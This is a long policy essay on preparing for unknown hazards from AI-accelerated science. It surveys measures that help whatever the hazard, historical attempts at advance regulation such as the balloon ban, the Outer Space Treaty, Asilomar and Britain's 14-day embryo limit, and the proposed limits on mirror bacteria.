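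With preparation, countries can start using experimental vaccines within days of declaring an outbreak. Rwanda began giving an experimental Marburg vaccine nine days after declaring an outbreak in September 2024, and Uganda started a vaccine trial against Sudan ebolavirus four days after declaring one in January 2025. In both cases researchers already had stored doses for a known virus, so these are better tests of logistics than of how fast countries could respond to a new virus. Political support for such preparation has weakened. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA was the fastest vaccine platform used against COVID-19.

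Even success would mean waiting more than three months. An outbreak could grow many thousandfold in that time, so people would meanwhile need masks, clean air and distancing.

### Reporting, reserve staff and exercises

Some preparations depend on people more than on equipment, and these cover the widest range of hazards. Since 1976, for example, pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, so investigators learn about a weakness before it causes a crash. A similar system for laboratories could collect reports about an escaped organism, an unexpectedly toxic compound or a material that kept growing. Watney also wants an independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport.

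Confidential reports help only if staff dare to make them. Winter and Bullock want the law to protect people who report dangers that break no rule, and they find that AI law does so only in part. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic AI risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. EU law has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, but generally not reports of dangers that break no law. American railway law is broader and protects workers who report any hazardous safety condition. That is the better model for protecting a laboratory technician who notices something nobody has seen before. Such protection would do little harm beyond some unfounded lawsuits and the occasional leak of a trade secret.

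Governments also need people who can interpret such a report. Watney proposes a technical reserve with quick security clearances, so that AI engineers could move between companies and government. Doctors and nurses in the American National Disaster Medical System already work roughly this way, becoming temporary federal employees when they deploy. But most of them have hospital jobs. The system can move staff to one flooded state, but in a national epidemic every nurse it calls up leaves a gap elsewhere. A reserve of chemists or materials scientists would have less of this problem, because their ordinary work can usually wait.

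Money set aside beforehand is just as useful across hazards, since a crisis fund not tied to a particular disease could also pay for the response to a poisoning. *Tracking covid-19* (McCarthy and Plichta, 2021) examined $125 billion that international institutions committed to poorer countries during the pandemic. Donors and lenders had arranged only 2 percent of it in advance and had paid out only 20 percent by the end of April 2020. Because 92 percent was loans, countries that could not borrow got less.

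Two exercises held before COVID-19 show how much follow-up matters. In December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed an outbreak of unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. When COVID-19 arrived weeks later, they used what they had worked out about testing. Britain had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 and concluded that its plans were inadequate for a severe one. Many of the resulting recommendations had not been fully carried out when COVID-19 came.

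### Coverage by hazard class

| Measure | Pathogen | Toxic chemical | Self-replicating material | Benefit if no new hazard comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platforms | Yes, mostly viruses | No | No | Vaccines for existing diseases |
| DNA order screening | Yes, if made from synthetic DNA | Only toxins that genes encode | Only if made with DNA | Very little |
| Agnostic sequencing | Yes | No | Only if it contains DNA or RNA | Tracks ordinary infections |
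| Filters and respirators | If airborne | Particles, and some gases with the right cartridge | If airborne | Less smoke and illness |
| Reporting and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer ordinary accidents |
| Reserve staff, exercises and crisis funds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Help in other emergencies |

Most of the measures that need special technology work only against biological hazards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides protective measures into those that make a harmful act harder, those that limit the first damage and those that repair it afterwards. Preventing a harmful act requires knowing how somebody would commit it, so DNA screening can help only against attacks that use synthetic DNA. Hospital beds and relief payments help whatever caused the harm. But measures that act later also let more harm through, so relying on them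 is a poor choice if the first release is catastrophic.

For an unfamiliar chemical, the most useful measure after incident reporting is probably to have doctors report unusual groups of symptoms. In July 2019 doctors in Wisconsin reported several teenagers with severe lung damage who had all used e-cigarettes. Other states found similar cases, and by November federal laboratories had found the oil vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from all 29 patients they tested. By February 2020 more than 2,700 people had been hospitalised or had died in the outbreak. Doctors raised the alarm quickly even though nobody was looking for that substance, but identifying it took four months. Having laboratories that can analyse unknown compounds, with staff on call, would shorten that time.

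The US National Guard also has 57 full-time teams that can be sent to identify a suspected chemical, biological or radioactive substance. They could secure a sample of a self-replicating material and keep people away from it. Little else on the list would help, because nobody knows what would stop the material from spreading. A government worried about this hazard has to rely more on learning about the work early and being able to halt it.

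### When budgets compete

One objection to no-regret measures is that money spent on one cannot be spent on another. In the invented table, cleaner air is always better than doing nothing, but a government that chose it over the vaccine platform would lose 100 units if a pathogen came. The "no-regret" label means only that a measure is better than nothing, and supporters of any programme have a reason to claim the label.

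This is a good reason to compare whole packages. If the effects simply add up, cleaner air together with reporting and reserve staff scores +280, +90, +70 and 0. The everyday benefits of clean air cover the cost of the staff, so the package never loses money. In practice the effects would overlap, since filters that slow a pathogen leave less for the staff to do. The objection is also weaker for cheap measures such as protecting whistleblowers, which seldom require governments to give up something like a vaccine programme. Watney estimates that a fully capable American centre for testing AI models would cost about $84 million a year, and says the main obstacle to funding it is inertia.

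### When preparations decay

Preparations lose value when nobody uses them. The United States released about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Lists of experts also go out of date. If a fifth of the people on a reserve list change jobs or lose interest each year, only about a third are left after five years.

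The best remedy is to give each measure an everyday use. Hospitals can draw on a stockpile every week and refill it, so that masks are used before they expire. Tracking influenza keeps a sequencing network's technicians in practice, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes continuous readiness the aim of biological monitoring. The rarest skills are harder to maintain this way, because no everyday work resembles containing a self-replicating material. To maintain those skills, a government has to pay for regular exercises and accept that it may never see a return.

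### When defence helps attackers

Research meant to protect people can also give someone the knowledge or means to hurt them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before a trial, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Still, every laboratory that studies a dangerous organism for defence increases the number of people who can handle it.

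The risk varies widely between measures. An attacker learns almost nothing from filters, crisis funds or whistleblower laws, whereas making a new pathogen to develop a vaccine against it is among the riskiest kinds of research. Screening software falls in between, because tests of its weaknesses show how to evade it. When Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that AI-designed proteins could get past such software, they told suppliers privately and helped update the programs before publishing in 2025. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data. The delay seems to have been worthwhile, but it depended on the defenders finding the weakness first.

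## How past attempts at advance regulation turned out

Filters and reserve staff reduce the harm from a dangerous technology, whereas most advance rules are meant to stop people from using it at all. Governments have written such rules since at least 1899, and some appear to have a perfect record. One treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and another forbids mining in Antarctica, and nobody has done either. But people might have refrained without the treaties, just as nobody has built a city on the sea floor even though no treaty forbids it.

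### How to tell whether a rule worked

An advance rule has succeeded if it came before people used the technology, changed their behaviour, and prevented use that would otherwise have happened. Dates usually show whether the rule came first, and records of cancelled projects can show a change in behaviour. It is much harder to show what people would have done without the rule, because an unused weapon looks the same whether armies gave it up or never wanted it. Governments also find it easiest to ban things they don't want, so a ban that nobody broke may just have been easy to keep.

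Some evidence can suggest that a rule held people back. A laboratory may stop at a legal limit it could have exceeded, or a government may cancel a weapon it was about to buy. People the rule does not cover may also go ahead with what it restricts.

Lists of famous cases are misleading about how often early action succeeds. In *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), JonahS looked for historical examples of people who had acted on forecasts of ten years or more. Carl Shulman replied that the ratio of successes to failures was "almost meaningless" because many of the examples were known only because of their foresight or impact. JonahS thought this was too strong, but both were interested in how the successes differed from the failures.

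Suppose governments wrote 100 early rules and ten of them worked. If historians remember eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, the success rate among the rules they remember will be 47 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The bias can also make early rules look less successful than they were, since critics of regulation have a reason to keep retelling failures such as the Audio Home Recording Act.

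### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to look beyond the best-known stories. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

- how many years ahead people acted
- how severe the threat was
- how new it was
- how little the wider scientific community supported the effort
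- how complex a prediction the solution required
- how specific the solution was to that threat
- how little feedback people received while they prepared

A high score therefore means that people acted early, largely alone and without much chance to learn from mistakes, whether or not they succeeded. Lead time accounted for 20 of the 44 weighting points and feedback for another 10, so these two criteria made up about two-thirds of the total weight.

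The average score was 5.6. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts how the physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and persuaded the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep the patent secret. Szilárd, included in the survey for comparison, scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, with 7.11.

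AI Impacts counted six cases as worth more study but described only five: Fleming's warning, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, encryption that could resist quantum computers, preparation for solar storms, and efforts against a fungus that kills banana plants. The choice of Szilárd as the standard is also debatable. An earlier study for MIRI rated his patent a poor example of foresight, because anything that releases so much energy is obviously dangerous and he had already fled the Nazis.

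The scores are very uncertain. The researcher's high estimate for a case was on average 80 percent higher than the low estimate, and more than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score. The survey is also only loosely about regulation. Only a few of its leads, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, involved binding rules. Others included the year 2000 computer bug, Hurricane Katrina and preparations for a religious apocalypse.

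AI Impacts' most useful finding was that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. The Swiss, for example, planned their mountain fortifications while watching which tactics worked in other countries' battles. AI Impacts could not tell whether feedback is common everywhere or AI is unusual in offering so little. Governments preparing for a new pathogen can learn from its relatives and from smaller outbreaks, but they would have no such precedents for a self-replicating material.

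*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a later work by AI Impacts, draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The value at stake ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, and social norms backed by enforceable rules seem to have strongly restrained pursuit of these technologies. But it is often unclear who could have collected that value, so companies and governments may have been less tempted than the totals suggest.

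Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies, and Maas has collected about 160 possible cases. Many of these still need proper investigation, as do most of the entries in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Nobody can say how often advance rules succeed until someone investigates these cases.

### Eight attempts compared

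The eight rules below are well-known cases, so the share that succeeded is weak evidence of how often advance regulation works. They are more useful for comparing the conditions under which rules held or failed.

| Rule | Timing | What it specified | Who enforced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague balloon declaration, 1899 | 12 years before the first bombs from an aeroplane | No explosives dropped from balloons or similar new devices, for five years | Nobody | Expired in 1905, and most great powers rejected the renewal |
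| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Before any such weapon was in orbit | No nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Governments, using their own intelligence | No known breach |
| Asilomar and the US DNA guidelines, 1975–76 | 2 years after the first engineered bacteria, 6 before the first drug | Containment matched to estimated risk | The main US research funder | Scientists complied, and the feared dangers did not appear |
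| Environmental modification treaty, 1977 | After military rainmaking, before anything larger | No hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | The UN Security Council, after a complaint | No formal complaint |
| UK embryo limit, 1990 | 26 years before laboratories could reach it | No embryo kept beyond 14 days | A licensing authority and the courts | Researchers stopped at the limit, but embryo models may fall outside it |
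| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Before any mining | No mineral activity except scientific research | Treaty members, through national law and inspections | No mining |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | After prototypes, before use in war | No lasers designed to blind people permanently | Each government for itself | No confirmed use in war |
| Marine geoengineering rules, 2013 | 20 years after the first trials at sea | No listed activity without a permit | National permit offices | Not in force |

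### The balloon ban and its five-year term

Bombing from balloons had a poor reputation in 1899. When Austria floated explosives over Venice in 1849, some drifted back and blew up over Austrian troops. The American delegate at The Hague, Captain Crozier, argued that such bombs would probably hit people not involved in the fighting. But he expected the technology to improve, so he proposed limiting the ban on them to five years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). Later commentators disagree about whether he also wanted a permanent ban.

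*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* (ICRC) bound countries only in wars between parties to it. If a country outside the agreement joined such a war, the ban stopped applying to everyone in it. Russia and Japan fought each other while the ban bound them both, and neither is known to have bombed the other from a balloon. This is weak evidence that the ban worked, because balloons were still almost impossible to aim.

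The ban expired on 4 September 1905. By the time governments met again in 1907, steerable airships and the first aeroplanes existed. They drew up a renewal that would last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), and neither had much of an air force for it to restrict.

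On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya carried out what Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane* calls the first aerial bombardment. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* explained at the time that the declaration bound neither country in that war, because Turkey had signed the renewal but Italy had not. The renewal is formally still in force, although the US War Department announced in 1942 that it "is not binding and will not be observed".

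Crozier's time limit was an honest response to uncertainty, but it meant the ban expired just before it could have made a difference. A permanent ban might not have done better, because the declaration let countries withdraw with a year's notice, and those with aircraft would probably have done so.

The same 1907 conference extended an older ban on bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by any means whatsoever". France, the leading air power, proposed this wording, and nobody voted against it. Governments that refused to give up aircraft were willing to accept a rule about the result of an attack. The protection was narrower, though, because a town defended by troops could still be a target.

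### Weapons that armies could do without

The Outer Space Treaty seems more impressive at first. In 1962 President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space, partly because the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit. Kennedy decided to seek a ban without inspections, since the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) traces how this led to a United Nations resolution in 1963 and then to the treaty's Article IV. Countries have "consistently respected" the ban, according to the Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026).

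The United States and the Soviet Union might not have put nuclear weapons in orbit even without the Outer Space Treaty. *The Cosmic Bomb*, a chapter in a history of American space policy, cites a 1962 US intelligence estimate that such weapons would have minimal military effectiveness in the near term. They had worse accuracy and reaction time than ordinary missiles. They still had some appeal, though not much. Some air force officers wanted them, and the strategist Thomas Schelling thought they might help deter a surprise attack. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the treaty as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition".

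The Soviet Union found a more attractive weapon that came close to violating the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. From 1968 it deployed 18 launchers for missiles that would enter a low orbit and drop their warheads before completing a full circuit. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that this was legal, arguing that the treaty was meant to stop countries from stationing warheads in orbit in peacetime and that the test flights had carried none. A senior American space official objected that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to complete a circuit. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* points out that McNamara's reading also protected America's own nuclear-armed interceptors. Both superpowers therefore preferred a narrow reading of the treaty once it affected a weapon they valued.

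The treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit may be facing its first serious test, almost sixty years after governments signed it. American officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing such a weapon to destroy satellites, which President Putin denies. In April 2026 the head of US Space Command said that the Russians were still thinking about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). Experts at a meeting described in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) saw a new incentive for such weapons, because armies increasingly rely on very large satellite networks and one explosion could damage many satellites at once. Another suspected Russian weapon would scatter hundreds of thousands of pellets instead, and the Lieber Institute's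 *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) asks whether that would breach the treaty.

The environmental modification treaty is even weaker evidence. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to prolong the rains and turn supply routes to mud. Governments then banned hostile techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, with artificial earthquakes and tidal waves in mind as well as rain. Nobody has made a formal complaint under the treaty, but that may be partly because nobody is known to have a usable earthquake weapon.

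Blinding lasers are a better test, because armies were about to acquire them. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes at long range, and the US Army was close to buying one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The protocol of October 1995 banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allowed range-finders and devices that only dazzle. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same month. The negotiations and the public campaign around them seem to have changed what a major army bought. But the army gave up little, because soldiers still had ordinary weapons for the same targets.

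### Limits that researchers wanted to cross

In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to easily join DNA from different species. Some worried about what they might create, and in 1974 a group of leading American researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. The following February, more than 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended rules for the research, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. They estimated the risk of each kind of experiment and matched the safety measures to it, as Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* explains. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants.

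Scientists wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments but waited, which is much better evidence of restraint than a weapon going unused. In most cases, though, they waited less than a year, and the basic technique already existed. The dangers that had worried them turned out to be effectively nonexistent, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace. Experts disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time. General laboratory safety seems to have improved, and the Asilomar conference may have headed off stricter regulation, which is a benefit only if that regulation would have been a mistake.

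The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, as experience accumulated, without needing a vote in Congress. As a result, the early mistake did relatively little harm. A less fortunate legacy is the assumption that an engineered organism is safe if it is physically contained. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that this assumption is little help with crops and other organisms that people intend to release.

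Britain's embryo limit is the best example of a rule that came well before the technology. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. It forbids keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's main axis), whichever comes first. The same act made breaking the limit a crime and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license and inspect laboratories.

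For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for nearly two weeks. Both ended their experiments by day 14, although the embryos might have developed further. The New York team was following international guidelines, since no American statute set the limit. Many researchers wanted to study the third week, when some birth defects and miscarriages originate, so the rule held back work that someone would otherwise have done.

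The definition of an embryo has caused more trouble than the number of days. The 1990 act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the act, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning. Higher courts later decided that the act had always covered cloned embryos.

*Embryo models* now raise a similar problem. Scientists grow them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and in 2023 some resembled a 14-day embryo in many respects. Most lawyers and scientists think that current models are not embryos under the act. A limit based on days would not work well for them anyway, because a model can skip the earliest stages. In 2024, British researchers adopted a voluntary code under which a committee reviews each project instead of applying a single time limit. The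 licensing authority has also supported extending the limit for real embryos to 28 days. The 14-day limit, which looked like a biological boundary in 1984, now looks more like a compromise that people can renegotiate.

### Antarctica and the open sea

Governments spent six years negotiating a convention to allow and regulate mining in Antarctica. They adopted the text in 1988, but Australia and France then refused to join. In 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty banned mining instead. The ban has no end date. From 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can request a conference to review it, but lifting it would require broad agreement and binding mining rules to replace it.

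Nobody has broken the ban, although some countries suspect Russia of using seismic surveys to look for oil as well as to do science. Mining under kilometres of ice, far from any port, would lose money at present prices. The ban may still have been useful, because it removed the reason to explore. If companies had found a rich deposit in the 1990s, their governments would have had much more to lose from a ban.

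The marine geoengineering rules had a similar start and a worse result. *Ocean fertilisation* means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2012 an American businessman arranged for about 100 tonnes of iron compounds to be put into the Pacific off western Canada, despite a non-binding international resolution against ocean fertilisation for anything except scientific research. The next year the members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, agreed to make that limit binding. The change takes effect only once two-thirds of the members accept it, and by 2025 fewer than ten of more than 50 had.

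Few companies have tried ocean fertilisation since. Several companies now sell carbon credits for adding alkaline minerals to seawater, a method that isn't on the 2013 list. Members can add new methods to the list, but this would have little effect until the rules are in force.

### What separates success from failure

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so eight cases cannot show which condition matters most. But a single counterexample can show that a condition is unnecessary or not enough on its own.

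The low value of the restricted activity explains the most about these outcomes. The bans on orbiting warheads, environmental warfare and Antarctic mining all restricted things that few governments were eager to do. But researchers also complied with limits on embryo research and DNA experiments that they valued, and the Montreal Protocol covered profitable chemicals. The rules for ocean fertilisation stalled even though nobody was making much money from it. Low value makes a ban easy to sign, but the balloon ban shows that such a ban may not hold once the weapon improves.

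A clear rule helps inspectors check compliance more than it persuades anyone to comply. The 14-day limit on embryo research is about as clear as a rule can be, but the ban on dropping explosives from balloons was also clear, and it did not last. The environmental treaty, by contrast, has a vague standard and no known violations. A precise limit also gives people something to work around, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles in space and researchers do with embryo models.

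The space and laser bans have both held without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. The difference is probably that the Soviet leadership badly wanted biological weapons. A rule can work without inspection while nobody has much reason to cheat, but a rule against a weapon that may become attractive can't rely on that.

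When only a few actors have a technology, they can agree quickly and watch each other. Two countries had satellites in 1962, and only a small number of laboratories could splice genes in 1974. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six comparable cases of private restraint. It suggests that restraint is more likely in small fields, especially when journals and respected scientists support it and governments seem ready to step in. But each member of a small group can also wreck an agreement. Only a few countries had serious air programmes in 1907, and their refusal made the balloon ban useless.

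The success of these rules depended on whether an institution could withhold something people needed. British laboratories needed licences and American biologists needed grants, but a ship carrying iron needed very little from anyone. Existing institutions helped several of the rules get started. The NIH already funded the research, and the Antarctic Treaty's members already met regularly. But the London Protocol's members also met regularly, and its geoengineering rules are still not in force, while the seabed authority has met for decades without finishing a mining code. Britain had no existing embryo authority and created one in the same act that set the limit.

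The power to refuse funding or a licence also fits the evidence better than the low value of what was restricted, if we count only the three cases with proof of changed behaviour: the DNA guidelines, the embryo limit and the laser protocol. A funder or licensing body backed the first two. Armies gave up blinding lasers without such a body, but they had good substitutes.

### What faster science would change

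AI-accelerated science would shorten the period in which a technology has little value and is easy for governments to ban. Most of the great powers accepted the balloon ban in 1899, but most stayed out of its renewal eight years later. At ten times the pace, those eight years of progress would take less than ten months. The original declaration took 13 months to go from signature to entry into force, according to the Netherlands Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, so at that pace it would have been out of date before it took effect.

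The embryo limit had 26 years to become normal practice before anyone could break it. If research had moved ten times as fast, the limit would have had about two and a half years, less than the six years Britain took to turn Warnock's recommendation into law. A tenfold speedup is an extreme case, because laboratory work will probably speed up less.

Small groups would also become harder to rely on. One of Kennedy's advisers thought 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. Six decades later, Porteous counts more than 48,600 tracked objects, with owners in over 190 countries. If AI gave many more laboratories the skills that only a few have today, a branch of biology could become similarly crowded within a few years. An informal agreement like the one in 1974 would then be much harder to reach, because its organisers could no longer know most of the people who had to keep it.

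Clear legal limits would also fail more often, because faster research would produce more ways to reach the same result. Cloning exposed a gap in the embryo law after about a decade, and stem-cell models exposed another some twenty years later. If such gaps appeared every two or three years, the law would need a standing body to decide what it covered.

AI would have mixed effects on inspection. A dangerous design on a computer leaves inspectors little to find, but making the organism or chemical still requires equipment and materials, which inspectors can look for. AI may also help inspectors. Experts at a meeting described by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought better sensors, combined with AI that merges their data, were making it more practical to check satellites for nuclear weapons.

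Faster research does less direct damage to licensing bodies and funders, because a laboratory that works ten times as fast still needs permission and money. Private investors might, however, replace a public funder that imposed unwelcome conditions. A licence is harder to avoid than a grant condition because it also binds privately funded laboratories, but it applies only in the country that issues it.

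## What can be specified without knowing the technology

Britain set its 14-day limit on human embryo research 26 years before any laboratory could reach it, but Parliament already knew what a human embryo was. The delegates who banned bombing from balloons were also familiar with balloons. If AI-accelerated science produces hazards that nobody has thought of, lawmakers will lack even this basic knowledge of what they need to regulate.

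### The unknown-object objection

A rule has to specify what people may not make, keep or do, clearly enough for an inspector to recognise a breach. Lawmakers who cannot name the technology cannot set a limit on it or decide who needs a licence. Defining a rule by effects has the same problem, because somebody has to think of an effect before anyone can write it into law. A rule that names neither is either too vague to obey or so general that it regulates only the government's own offices. Officials may also use broad powers against familiar activities while the new danger develops elsewhere.

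In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that scientists made all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. If political events sped up too, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

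They write that the world could have prepared in some ways, but that many of the major challenges were "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard to predict them. They add that most future technologies may be ones that nobody has imagined yet. Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity before writing rules rests on a similar doubt. But failing to foresee a technology doesn't necessarily prevent people from writing useful rules for it, and the years after 1925 offer a way to check how much it does.

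### A drafter in 1925

Imagine a government lawyer in 1925 who has to prepare for a century of science in ten years and has no idea what it will bring. The lawyer writes five clauses:

1. Anyone whose research reveals a new way to cause mass harm must tell a named office before publishing.
2. A minister may halt any research or sale for 90 days if it poses a grave and immediate danger.
3. Whoever makes or releases something dangerous must pay for the harm, even if they were careful.
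4. Nobody may keep listed poisons, explosives or radioactive substances without a licence.
5. Governments must consult one another within 30 days of learning of a new danger.

None of this would have been far-fetched. Since the 1860s, English courts had held people liable without fault for dangerous things that escaped from their land. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. American factory workers who painted watch dials with radium were already falling ill.

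The table shows how well the clauses fit three technologies that the lawyer could not have known about. The results are judgements, since nobody can test how the clauses would have worked over the century.

| Clause | Nuclear weapons | Persistent pesticides | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Useful in America, harmful in Germany | Missed, unless users had to report too | Worked |
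| Emergency halt | Missed | Missed, and harmful if used early | Worked if short, harmful if long |
| Liability | Missed | Mostly missed | Little harm to compensate |
| Licences for materials | Covered uranium | Missed | Missed, or harmful if very broad |
| Consultation | Missed | Some help | Worked |

The lawyer's reporting clause has the strongest case. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. They had no obvious office to send it to, and an intermediary didn't get it to the president until October. But chemists in Berlin had made the crucial discovery, nuclear fission. Under the clause, they would have had to tell the Nazi government before anyone else. Instead, they published openly in January 1939, which alerted physicists everywhere. A duty to report is therefore safer if it doesn't automatically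 delay publication.

The clause would not have covered the insecticide DDT, for a different reason. When the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT killed insects, he had nothing alarming to report. The warnings came years later from biologists who found dead birds after spraying. A reporting rule would have had to cover people who noticed harm as well as people who made discoveries. The clause fits genetic engineering best, because the researchers themselves warned of the risks.

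An emergency halt would have been little use against the bomb, because the governments that could have ordered one wanted the weapon. DDT did its damage too slowly to count as an immediate danger, and a minister who banned it early out of caution would have taken it away from the doctors who used it against typhus in Naples in the winter of 1943–44. A 90-day halt would have suited gene splicing in 1974, when scientists wanted a pause anyway, but longer halts would have delayed useful work over dangers that never appeared. In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, the law professor Alta Charo recalls that some American states and towns restricted gene-splicing research before the federal government did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some experiments for about seven months.

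Liability does not deter a state at war. It would have done little about DDT either, because the victims included eagles and falcons that nobody owned, and scientists took until the late 1960s to connect the pesticide with the birds' thin eggshells. Delay was also a problem for the radium workers, because New Jersey gave them only two years to sue and their illness took longer to appear. A lawyer could have prevented that without knowing anything about radium, by starting the two-year limit when a victim could reasonably discover the harm.

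The licensing clause would have covered uranium, though the lawyer would have been worried about poisoning rather than explosions. It would have missed DDT, which seemed attractive because it was much less poisonous to people than the arsenic sprays farmers used in 1925. Gene splicing needed only bacteria and enzymes, and a list broad enough to include all bacteria would have required every hospital laboratory and cheese maker to get a licence.

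Consultation worked for genetic engineering because scientists from many countries were willing to meet at Asilomar. Consultation might also have led to earlier limits on DDT, which no global treaty restricted until 2001. But Germany had left the League of Nations before anyone discovered fission, and no great power would have shared such a secret with its rivals.

The objection therefore explains only some of the failures. The lawyer would have missed DDT because few people in 1925 thought of a chemical's persistence as a danger, and gene splicing because nobody knew what materials it would use. But a lawyer who knew all about fission would have had the same trouble with the bomb, because governments wanted it. Clauses that specify who must be told, or when a claim expires, did better than clauses that depend on a list or on an idea of what is dangerous.

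Three famous technologies are a small sample, and it is easy to improve a clause after seeing how it failed. The compressed calendar would also have made every deadline harder to meet. On that calendar, the 90-day halt would have taken up almost half the time between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, and the 30-day consultation about a seventh.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

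Mirror bacteria are a present-day hazard that allows a fairer test, because nobody yet knows how it will turn out. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium* would reverse both. Ordinary life cannot evolve into one, because all these molecules would have to flip at once, but scientists might one day build one.

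In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. They explain that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could still grow, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

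They do not trust containment. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, but once the bacterium existed, somebody else could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

The group estimated that the ability to build one was at least a decade away. Two of its members, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years, as does *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). If all the necessary research went ten times faster, that range would shrink to one to three years, though the laboratory chemistry will probably speed up by less than that.

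The proposed limits are quite specific:

- no research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and no funding for it
- no production of a complete mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell
- possible monitoring of purchases of mirror nucleosides and oligonucleotides, the building blocks and short strands of mirror DNA and RNA
- regular review as science opens new routes

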